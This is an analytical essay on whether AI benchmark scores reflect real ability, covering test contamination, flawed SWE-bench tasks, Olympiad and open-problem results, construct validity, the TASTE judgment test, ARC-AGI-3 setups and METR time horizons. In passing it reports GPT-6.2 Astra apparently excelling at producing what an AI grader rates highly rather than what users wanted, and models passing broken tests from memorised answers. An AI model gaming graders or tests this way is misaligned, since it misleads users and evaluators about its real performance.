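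Scores could fall on the new problems because they are harder, so Zhang and colleagues checked whether they were. They showed people five problems, four old and one new, and asked them to pick out the new one. People succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Under a time limit, people solved slightly more of the new problems than the old ones. Two language models trained on data from before GSM8K existed did about equally well on both sets.

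Accuracy on the new problems was up to 8% lower than on GSM8K. Phi and Mistral models of almost every size had gaps, while the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had little or none. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's questions word for word also tended to have larger gaps, which suggests that some of the test had leaked into their training data. Several little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard did much worse on the new problems, probably because their developers had tuned them for the old ones.

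Even models with large gaps could solve new problems. Phi-2's accuracy fell by 6% on GSM1k, but it still solved more than half of the problems. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and Zhang and colleagues doubt that Mistral cleaned the data for that model alone. They think it more likely that a strong enough model learns to do the arithmetic even if it has seen the answers. If so, finding test questions in the training data doesn't show that the score would have been lower without them.

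### Altered versions of MATH problems

MATH, unlike GSM8K, was one of the benchmarks in the forecasting contests. For *MATH-Perturb* (2025), Huang, Guo and colleagues took 279 problems from MATH's hardest level and had twelve PhD students write two variants of each. The simple variant has a different answer but can still be solved by the original method, while the hard variant changes the wording slightly so that this method fails.

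One original problem is to find the probability that three people chosen at random from ten at a round table are sitting in consecutive seats. The answer is 1/12. In the hard variant, the three give presentations in a set order, and the problem is to find the probability that the first is sitting next to the second and the second next to the third. The answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got the variant wrong in 10 of 20 attempts. In 3 of those 10, it treated the variant as the original problem.

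Huang and colleagues tested 18 models without letting them run code. These are six of the results.

| Model | Original | Simple variant | Hard variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 58.8% | 51.6% | 27.2% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

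MetaMath's accuracy fell the most on the simple variants, by 13.6 points. But the 279 problems come from both MATH's training set, which developers may use openly, and its test set, which determines the official score. MetaMath's accuracy dropped from 32.3% to 7.3% on the training problems and rose slightly on the test problems. On test problems alone, the largest fall for any of the 18 models was 7 points.

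Every model scored lower on the hard variants, but these are harder by design, so the drops can't be attributed to contamination alone. Huang and colleagues sampled 20 errors per model and estimated that memorised methods caused about 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

*Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) reports much larger losses, of over 50%, on elementary reasoning questions in Chinese with one condition subtly changed. Adding instructions or worked examples did not fix the problem. A model that answers the familiar version may be treating the change as a typo, and the paper notes that a remedy should not make models too strict about typos. This weakness is real, but it appears on questions that look almost the same as well-known ones, so it is poor evidence about how models do on problems with no familiar version.

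### Taking contamination out of the MATH record

In June 2022 Google's Minerva scored 50.3% on MATH, while forecasters had expected 12.7%. The table subtracts the largest losses that researchers have found on altered MATH problems. The last two rows use a 2024 study by Srivastava and colleagues, which Huang and colleagues cite. In that study, changing the numbers in MATH problems lowered scores by 58% to 80% of their original value.

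| Loss to subtract | What remains of 50.3% |
|---|---|
| 7.0 points (simple variants, test problems only) | 43.3% |
| 13.6 points (simple variants, all problems) | 36.7% |
| 31.5 points (hard variants, all problems) | 18.8% |
| 58% of the score | 21.1% |
| 80% of the score | 10.1% |

Only the last row falls below the forecast. If Minerva's real ability had been 12.7%, contamination would have had to supply three-quarters of its correct answers. Minerva would have had to memorise the answers to about 43% of the test, by the formula above.

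The calculation assumes that Minerva was no more contaminated than the worst of the models in these studies. The result also depends on whether one subtracts points or a proportion. MetaMath's 13.6-point drop was nearly two-thirds of its score, and losing the same proportion would leave Minerva with 17.9%, still above the forecast but not by much.

Another assumption is that changing a question removes the whole benefit of having seen it. A model that memorised the method could still solve the simple variants, so they may understate contamination. But the comparison is also slightly unfair to the forecasters' critics, because the table sets a score with contamination removed against the 12.7% forecast, which was for the published score and included any contamination the forecasters expected.

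Srivastava and colleagues' upper figure is hard to dismiss for 2022, because the best model they tested, GPT-4, is closer in time to Minerva than most of the models in *MATH-Perturb* are. The evidence that forecasters underestimated AI is stronger for later years. In 2021, the same forecasters expected a score of a little over 50% by June 2025. By February 2025, o1-mini could solve 95% of newly altered problems from MATH's hardest level, and 78% of those that needed a new method. The forecast was therefore far too low even for questions whose answers could not have leaked.

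### Dated questions and recall tests in programming

Programming contests offer another check, because every problem has a publication date. Jain and colleagues collected 511 problems that three contest sites published between May 2023 and May 2024. They compared each model's results on problems published before and after the date its developer stopped collecting training data.

A DeepSeek model released in late 2023 solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems published in May 2023 and almost none of those published in September. GPT-4o also did worse on LeetCode problems published after its training data ended. Results for GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro and Claude 3 stayed fairly steady over the same months, so the later problems were probably not much harder. Models also showed no comparable fall on problems from AtCoder, a different site. The contamination was severe but apparently limited to some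 models and one source of problems.

A fall from 60% to almost nothing is far larger than any in the mathematics studies, so the calculation for MATH can't be applied to programming. SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark that mattered most in the forecasts, is a set of 500 bug reports and feature requests from 12 public Python projects. Researchers have tested it for contamination by withholding information a model should need to solve the problems.

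In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models a project's name and the text of a report, but none of the code, and asked which file needed changing. The best model named a correct file for 76% of the reports. On 245 reports from seven other popular projects, no model got more than 53%. The difference remained when Liang and colleagues left out reports that mentioned a file or an import.

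Much of the 76% may reflect legitimate knowledge. A programmer who knows a project well can often guess where a bug is, and the 53% suggests that models can do this for popular projects generally. The gap between the two figures is more suspicious. Some of it may come from models knowing the 12 projects better than the seven, but accuracy was also lower on newer reports from the same 12 projects, which points to memory of particular bugs.

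In another test, Liang and colleagues gave models only the code just before a faulty passage. Claude 4 Opus wrote the exact corrected code for at least one passage in 31.6% of tasks, the highest rate of any model tested. Some passages may be short enough to guess. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) describes a more gradual test, in which experts reveal a report to the model piece by piece and check each response for details they have not yet shown it.

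### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had published in 2024. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains the decision. OpenAI had used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks, with up to 15 attempts per task to draw out details. All three models reproduced the fix or the wording of some tasks. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini produced one fix, including the line numbers. OpenAI published examples rather than a count of affected tasks, so its evidence does not show how many points contamination added.

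The same investigation found flawed tasks that lower scores. Engineers examined 138 tasks that o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and judged 59.4% of them to have serious flaws. Some tests, for example, required a function with a particular name that the task description never mentioned. A correct fix would fail such a test unless it used that name, either by chance or from memory.

These flaws increase the advantage a model gets from contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it mentioned an option that the software's developers had added in a later release, and the tests required that option.

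About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. If they were all impossible without inside knowledge, an uncontaminated system could score at most 84%. The record at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, so the flaws may explain why progress slowed near that score. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that only 5% to 10% of the questions were flawed.

Contamination does little to excuse the forecasters on SWE-bench Verified, because the AI Digest's respondents predicted 88%, which was already too high. Removing leaked answers would lower the actual score and widen their error. The benchmark's flawed tests partly excuse them, since a system without leaked answers could hardly have earned some of the points they expected.

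OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, on which it had found fewer and milder cases of contamination. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. On that estimate, a model that passed every sound task would score only 70%, so at least ten of the 80 points must have come from broken tasks. Some of those had tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass.

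### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

FrontierMath's questions were new and mostly unpublished, which should have protected them from ordinary contamination. But Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems, owns them, and can see the solutions to all but a planned set of 50. Epoch AI did not disclose OpenAI's involvement until OpenAI announced its o3 results in December 2024, and many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about the arrangement.

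Critics objected to the secrecy and the weak safeguards. On the Effective Altruism Forum, bruce pointed out that the protected set did not yet exist. Replying in the LessWrong discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI acknowledged that it should have insisted on openness with contributors, and added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI kept to a verbal agreement, but nothing in the dispute shows that OpenAI broke it. Even without training, access could help a developer, for instance in choosing which version of a model to release. But access cannot explain all the progress, because Google had no such arrangement and set the record with Gemini 2.5 in August 2025.

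The benchmark also had errors. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the set, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Some of the rise to 94% by September may therefore have come from these changes. If so, the earlier scores were too low, and forecasters underestimated ability by slightly more than it appeared.

### New Olympiad problems

The International Mathematical Olympiad avoids most of these difficulties. Its six problems are new each year, and contestants must write full proofs, so a lucky final answer earns little credit. In 2024 a Google system solved four of the six and reached silver level after two to three days of computation. A year later, Google's Gemini worked within the students' 4.5-hour limit, according to the Himalaya Times (2025).

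AI systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42 at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for gold. Dawn (2025) quotes the Olympiad's president confirming Google DeepMind's score, while OpenAI had three former medallists grade its proofs. No AI system solved the sixth problem, usually the hardest. The organisers could not rule out human help.

The 2026 contest, held in Shanghai in July, removed part of that doubt. The organisers gave companies the problems only after the students had taken the exam, set a time limit and graded the solutions, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Huawei and Xiaohongshu, the Chinese social media company also known as RedNote, both reported full marks. Seven of the 666 students also got full marks. Xiaohongshu said the rules banned human help, but this is the company's account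 of its own test.

Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reports that Xiaohongshu's system was the lightest of a family of three models, so the result did not depend on the largest model available. Deedy Das, an investor, reported giving the problems to four other leading models, all of which scored 42. This trial was informal, but it makes it harder to attribute the official results to special preparation by two companies.

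A new contest problem can still resemble old ones, and developers can train models on decades of Olympiad proofs. Human contestants practise in a similar way. Because of this training, the result shows less about the model's ability at other work, but the model still has to produce a new proof.

### Problems nobody had solved

An open problem has no known solution for a model to have memorised. By mid-August 2026, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions with proofs or counterexamples that proof-checking programs had verified, according to Ajeya Cotra's review of her forecasts for Planned Obsolescence (2026). In January she had given AI only about a 20% chance of writing a paper worthy of a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue by the end of the year. By August she judged the mathematics good enough but was less sure that AI could write the papers.

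A proof-checking program accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic, so a reader does not have to trust the model's reasoning. The reader still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem.

Todd notes that by October the number of solved problems had grown into the hundreds. In September, AI seems to have solved the Millennium Prize Problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how liquids and gases flow. The problem is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can break down.

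Mathematicians have not yet validated the Navier–Stokes solution. A mistake in it would not support the contamination objection, because a mistaken new proof is not a memorised answer. Nor would it affect the results that proof-checking programs have verified.

An obscure problem may have a forgotten solution in an old paper, so a few of the hundreds of solutions could be rediscoveries. A forgotten solution is implausible for a problem as closely studied as Navier–Stokes. The high scores in mathematics therefore reflected real ability, even if contamination raised some of them. Forecasters who expected low scores because they thought AI was far from doing hard mathematics underestimated its ability as well as its scores.

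The same conclusion does not hold for every benchmark in the forecasting contests. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, the best score in June 2022 was about 68%, while forecasters had predicted 57.1%. Zhang and colleagues found that models lost up to about eight points on GSM1k. Contamination on that scale would lower the MMLU score to about 60% and explain most of the miss, although the leading models in their study lost much less.

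Cybench is harder to judge. Its tasks come from past hacking contests, whose participants often publish their solutions, and the best score beat the forecast by 20 points. Contamination could account for the whole gap if its effect was as large as in DeepSeek's LeetCode results, but would account for almost none of it if the effect was as small as it was for the leading models on GSM1k. Testing the same systems on hacking problems newer than their training data would show which effect size is closer.

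## Whether benchmarks test too narrow a range of ability

A model can score well on questions it has never seen and still lack the ability that people infer from the score. Psychologists face the same problem when they test traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. They use the term "construct validity" for how well a test measures what it is meant to measure.

### From word problems to reasoning

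*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) separates the ability a benchmark is meant to measure from the task and the scoring rule. GSM8K, the set of grade-school arithmetic problems on which Scale AI tested models for contamination, is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to answer short word problems. A problem of this type might read, "A baker fills four trays with 12 rolls each, sells 30 rolls and packs the rest in bags of six. How many bags does the baker need?" A model gets credit only if its final answer exactly matches the correct one, which here is 3.

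A model that reasons well can still lose points on GSM8K if it misunderstands the story, multiplies incorrectly or gives the answer in the wrong form. But the format also helps the model, because each problem supplies every number needed, asks one clear question and has one right answer. A baker deciding whether to open a second shop has to work out which numbers matter and where to find them, and GSM8K doesn't test whether a model can do that.

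Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school maths questions, but they are more doubtful about treating the score as a measure of logical reasoning. The strength of a benchmark result as evidence therefore depends on the claim it is used to support. A forecaster who said in 2021 that AI would not solve competition mathematics by 2025 was wrong about an ability that MATH measures fairly directly. The MATH score is much weaker evidence against a forecaster who said that AI would not be able to reason.

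### A review of 445 benchmarks

To see how common such problems are, Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search and a screening by GPT-4o mini reduced these to 522. Twenty-nine experts then read them and kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. The experts answered the same questions about each one.

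| Feature | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines the ability it tests | 78.2% |
| Offers evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Scores at least some answers by exact match | 81.3% |
| Uses error estimates or statistical tests to compare models | 16.0% |

Nearly half of the definitions of what the benchmarks measured were of contested ideas, such as harmlessness. Many benchmarks also took questions from convenient sources, which can make them unrepresentative in ways that are easy to miss. For example, AIME, an American mathematics contest, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A good AIME score therefore would not predict how well a model handles large numbers.

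The experts' judgments were somewhat unreliable. When two of them reviewed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and anything published after 2024.

A defect in a benchmark can make its scores too high or too low. About a fifth of the benchmarks require answers in a special format, which can lower a capable model's score. The defects would support the forecasters only if they made AI look more capable than it is, and the shortage of real-world tasks is the defect most likely to do that.

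### Tasks that are easy to check

Researchers like exact matching because it is cheap and leaves no room for disagreement over scoring. Developers like to train models on tasks that can be scored this way. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and the developer strengthens whatever led to correct answers, which works best when the developer can quickly tell which answers are correct. So the tasks that are easiest to turn into benchmarks are also among the easiest to train on.

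Suppose half the work in some job is easy to check and half is not, and a model starts out succeeding at 20% of each. Training raises its success rate to 90% on the first half and 30% on the second. Its score on a benchmark of checkable tasks will rise from 20% to 90%, while its success rate over the whole job rises from 20% to 60%. The model has improved a great deal at the job, but by much less than the benchmark suggests.

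Liu, Ho and colleagues at OpenAI built LifeSciBench, a set of 750 expert-written tasks, because most biology benchmarks ask narrow questions of fact, while real research is often ambiguous and requires several judgment calls. Similarly, in software, a project's maintainers may reject code that passes every automatic test.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, from November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan put this gap near the centre of their position, describing a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. But they also call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. They think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability. They hold a version of the modest objection, which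 accepts the scores as real but disputes how well they reflect ability on other kinds of task.

Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, makes a similar prediction in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He calls the model impressive but suspects that it will perform best in verifiable domains and have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. Early impressions of its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, fit the prediction. Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that the model solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted. It also seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. These are impressions from a blogger and other users, not measurements, and they concern one model, but they show how a system could improve on tests without improving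 as much at helping people.

### Right once and right every time

A record score does not always show how often a system fails. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured reliability on questions that most people find easy. One involves counting how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another involves naming the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

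Humanity's First Exam has 544 questions in 136 families, each with one original question and three close variants (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, and with several tries they could solve every family. But when a model had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and related variants, their average fell to 85.8%. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%.

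Some of that fall is simple arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right with probability

$$0.97^4 \approx 0.89$$

A system that gets each step right 97% of the time will complete a 20-step job, in which every step must succeed, about 54% of the time (0.97²⁰). An error rate of 3%, which hardly affects a benchmark score, can therefore cause nearly half of these jobs to fail, though a system that notices and repairs its own mistakes will do better.

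The exam is a poor guide to how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues looked for questions that models got wrong. They kept an original question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less on visual tasks than on text. These results give some support to forecasters who doubted that AI could read pictures reliably, but they provide little evidence about mathematics or programming, where most of the missed forecasts were.

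### One model, two scores

Scores also depend on the setup testers use to run a model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game, while the best AI model scored 0.50%, according to R&D World. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the setup.

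ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. In the standard setup, which is the same for every developer's models, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup uses OpenAI's own features to carry the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and to compress long conversations. At low reasoning effort, the gap was even wider, with the model scoring 17.5% in the standard setup and 98.0% in the adapted one.

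The newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapted setup, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*, and 70.3% with the standard one, a figure Mowshowitz quotes from ARC Prize. A forecast of 75% for the best score at the end of 2026 would be 25 points too low by the first measure and almost five too high by the second. Developers clearly prefer the higher score. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 99.9% and says that the model "saturates" the benchmark.

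Still, the adapted setup that produced the higher score may be the fairer comparison with people, because a person playing these games does not lose their train of thought after every move. If so, the standard score understates what the system can do. ARC Prize reports both scores and thinks that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions too.

In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. This is good evidence that it can learn unfamiliar rules quickly. ARC Prize points out that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, so the result is weaker evidence about open-ended work.

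### What a point is worth

A model's gain on a benchmark doesn't reliably measure how much its ability has improved. If 60 of a test's 300 problems can be solved with the same technique, a model that learns the technique gains 20 percentage points at once. Another model might make a deeper advance, solve three of the hardest problems and gain only one point.

The value of a percentage point of benchmark score also varies with the task. An autopilot that lands safely 99% of the time is useless, so nearly all the value comes from the last percent. But a system that proves 1% of open conjectures is already valuable if someone can check the proofs.

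We therefore can't rank forecasting errors by their size in points. The 2022 forecast for MATH was 38 points too low and the AI Digest's forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low, but the MATH forecasters weren't necessarily nearly twice as wrong about AI. Time is a better unit of comparison because a year is the same length on every benchmark. Minerva was three years early on MATH, but that is evidence only about competition problems, and progress on other work may have been faster or slower.

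### Testing judgment

Some abilities, such as choosing which research to do, are hard to test because there is no answer key. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tried to test this choice by asking models which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals and recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field to score them.

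At first, when one researcher preferred a proposal, the others shared that preference only 53% of the time, about what chance would produce. Baig and colleagues had the researchers discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores, then kept only judgments that a researcher felt strongly confident about and pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. That left 92 pairs of proposals, on which they estimate that other researchers agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time.

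The best model on TASTE, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the chosen answer 60% of the time, and most other models were close to 50%. Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November 2026 (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*). None did clearly better than chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

With only 92 pairs, luck can move a score a long way. The standard error for a model that guesses is

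$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{92}} \approx 5.2 \text{ percentage points}$$

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models. If all 19 had guessed independently, the best would have scored about 60%, which is what Fable 5 scored. Two other results are better evidence that Fable 5 has some ability of this kind. Its score rose from 48% to 60% as it used more reasoning, and it scored 69% on the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions.

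If those figures come from the same runs, Fable 5 got only about four of the other 18 pairs right, which is worse than guessing. In each of these pairs, both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to. When the question was hidden, their scores on these pairs rose by 17 points. A model may therefore score below chance because it applies the wrong standard, not because it can't tell good research from bad.

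The human answers are also open to doubt, because they record what researchers thought of a proposal and nobody carried out the research to see whether it worked. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and argued that neither they nor the models had enough time and resources to form a considered opinion. Other tests of judgment are appearing, including METR's judgment tasks and SoundnessBench. For SoundnessBench, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,099 real research proposals to test whether models can spot flawed methods before anyone spends time and money on them.

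TASTE gives the modest objection some support. The models it covers came out between late 2025 and August 2026. Mathematics scores rose enormously over that period, but TASTE scores show no clear upward trend. The uncertainty for each model is about ten points either way, so a slow improvement would be hard to see.

### Why designers chose cheap proxies

Epoch AI suggests that realistic tests are scarce because AI improved so quickly that researchers did not realise how soon their benchmarks would be out of date. In 2016, people who worked on language models tended not to think of using them for economically useful work. A benchmark only had to show whether one weak system was better than another, and simple, cheap questions were enough to do this. A realistic test of an accountant's job would have cost far more, and every model would have failed it.

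If this is right, benchmarks are narrow partly because experts underestimated AI, and sceptics who object that the tests are narrow are pointing to a result of that underestimation. But this doesn't make the tests better measures of ability, and most of their designers didn't enter forecasting contests. Low expectations also don't fully explain the narrowness, since designers in 2026 know that models can be useful and still find messy work expensive to grade.

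### Scores that rise together

Models that lead in mathematics usually do well in programming and general knowledge too, which we would not expect if each benchmark measured only its own narrow skill. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two things to look for in such a pattern. Tests of the same ability should rank models similarly (convergent validity), and they should agree with one another more than with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). Agreement among all tests would suggest a general ability, but would make it harder to say that a mathematics benchmark measures mathematics in particular.

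The Epoch Capabilities Index assumes that one general ability lies behind all the scores. Its method is the one in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and gives the expected score of model m on benchmark b as

$$s_{mb} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope α determines how sharply scores rise as capability passes that point. Epoch AI has a large table of scores and uses a computer to find the values of C, D and α that together best reproduce it.

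The method can compare models that have never been run on the same benchmark. Suppose α is 1 for both an easy benchmark and a hard one. An old model scores 50% on the easy benchmark and a new model scores 50% on the hard one, so each model's capability equals the difficulty of its benchmark. A third model, run on both, scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 12% on the hard one, so its capability is two units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and two units below the hard one's. The two difficulties are therefore four units apart, and so are the capabilities of the old and new models.

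Part of this precision comes from the assumptions. Epoch AI chooses the zero and the size of the units, and its score for GPT-5 went from 2.7 to 150 when it changed the scale. The spacing between models also depends on using the same S-shaped curve for every benchmark. Another curve could fit the scores about as well and change the distances between models somewhat, though usually the order would be much the same.

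A common factor is also weaker evidence of a general ability than it seems. Among children aged four to fourteen, those with larger feet tend to know more words and run faster, because all three increase with age. One factor would summarise these measurements well, but we could not tell from it whether a child can swim, which depends on whether anyone has taught them. Similarly, newer models are usually trained with more computing power and data, and their developers train them for many popular benchmarks at once. Scores would then rise together even if some untested abilities hardly changed.

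Using the index's equation to predict how well a model will do a new kind of work requires the difficulty and slope for that work, which nobody can estimate without scores on it. For example, if a model succeeds half the time and its capability on the index rises by three units, its success rate goes to 95% when the slope is 1 but only to 57% when the slope is 0.1.

ARC-AGI-3 and TASTE give an early idea of how much the rate of improvement varies between tasks. Scores on ARC-AGI-3's standard setup rose from under 1% to 62.7% in about six months, so recent progress extended to a kind of game that models couldn't play at first, although developers may have trained for it once it was public. On TASTE, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, even though both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. The ARC-AGI-3 results, like those in mathematics, contradict the forecast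 that AI would be bad at everything. The TASTE results are consistent with the forecast that AI would remain poor at judging research, but 92 pairs of proposals are too few to confirm it.

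## Measuring AI by the length of task it can complete

Readers need to know how hard each test is to compare 60% on one benchmark with 60% on another. The Epoch Capabilities Index places models on a common scale, but its units mean nothing outside the index. METR's time horizons measure AI in a familiar unit, the time a skilled person would need for the tasks the AI can complete.

Measuring task length is one reply to the complaint that benchmark scores don't reflect real capability. A model that goes from completing hour-long tasks to day-long ones seems able to do work that someone might pay for. There is also reason to expect length to matter, because AI agents often seem to have the skills for each step of a job but struggle to string many steps together, according to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

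*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method, partly because ordinary benchmarks saturate too quickly to compare GPT-2 with a model from 2025.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues began with 170 tasks. Sixty-six were single steps in a software developer's work that take people between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script from a list of four file names. Most of the others take between a minute and 30 hours. One nine-minute task was to find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task was to rewrite parts of a program for testing trading strategies to make it 30 times faster.

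Next, METR timed professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity on the tasks. They had about five years' experience on average, and their roughly 800 attempts took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. The researchers had no timings for 21 tasks and estimated their lengths themselves.

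Each AI system then attempted each task about eight times, and a program scored the attempts. Kwa and colleagues counted every attempt as a success or a failure, and fitted a curve to each system's results:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Here t is the human time for the task. The fitting procedure finds the values of h and β that best match the system's successes and failures. When t equals h, the formula gives a probability of 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how much the probability of success falls each time the task length doubles. The equation has the same form as the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, with human time in place of estimated difficulty.

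Suppose a system has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.7. Its chance of success is 80% when the quantity inside σ equals ln(0.8/0.2), which is about 1.39. So

$$\log_2\frac{12}{t} = \frac{1.39}{0.7} \approx 1.98, \qquad t \approx \frac{12}{2^{1.98}} \approx 3 \text{ hours}$$

The 80% horizon is therefore about three hours. The whole curve looks like this:

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
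|---|---|
| 1.5 hours | 89% |
| 3 hours | 80% |
| 6 hours | 67% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 33% |
| 48 hours | 20% |

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, implying slopes of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. Extending the curve in the example to 99% success would give a horizon of about eight minutes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR does not report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

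A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the system works on them. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so a system can succeed reliably at some and fail reliably at others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its 50% horizon at the time was about 2 hours 17 minutes.

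Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found the same pattern across 26 AI systems in their reanalysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. When a system attempted the same task several times, it either always succeeded or always failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. A user who learns which tasks a system can do may therefore find it much more dependable than they would expect from its 50% horizon.

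### How fast horizons have grown

METR first reported in March 2025 that the longest 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In a later version of the paper, the horizon rises from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, with a doubling time of 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240). Kwa and colleagues were more confident in this rate than in any single model's horizon, because a set of tasks that happened to be easy for AI would raise every model's horizon at once.

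In January 2026 METR moved to a larger set of 228 tasks, increasing the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the change raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered that for one version of GPT-4 by 57%, although the models had not changed. Because estimates rose for recent models and fell for older ones, progress since 2023 looked faster on the new tasks.

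By May the new set of tasks was also too easy. When METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, came out in November and used much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

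| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| First tasks, since 2019 | 207 days | 3.4 times |
| First tasks, since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| January 2026 tasks, since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| January 2026 tasks, since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10 times |

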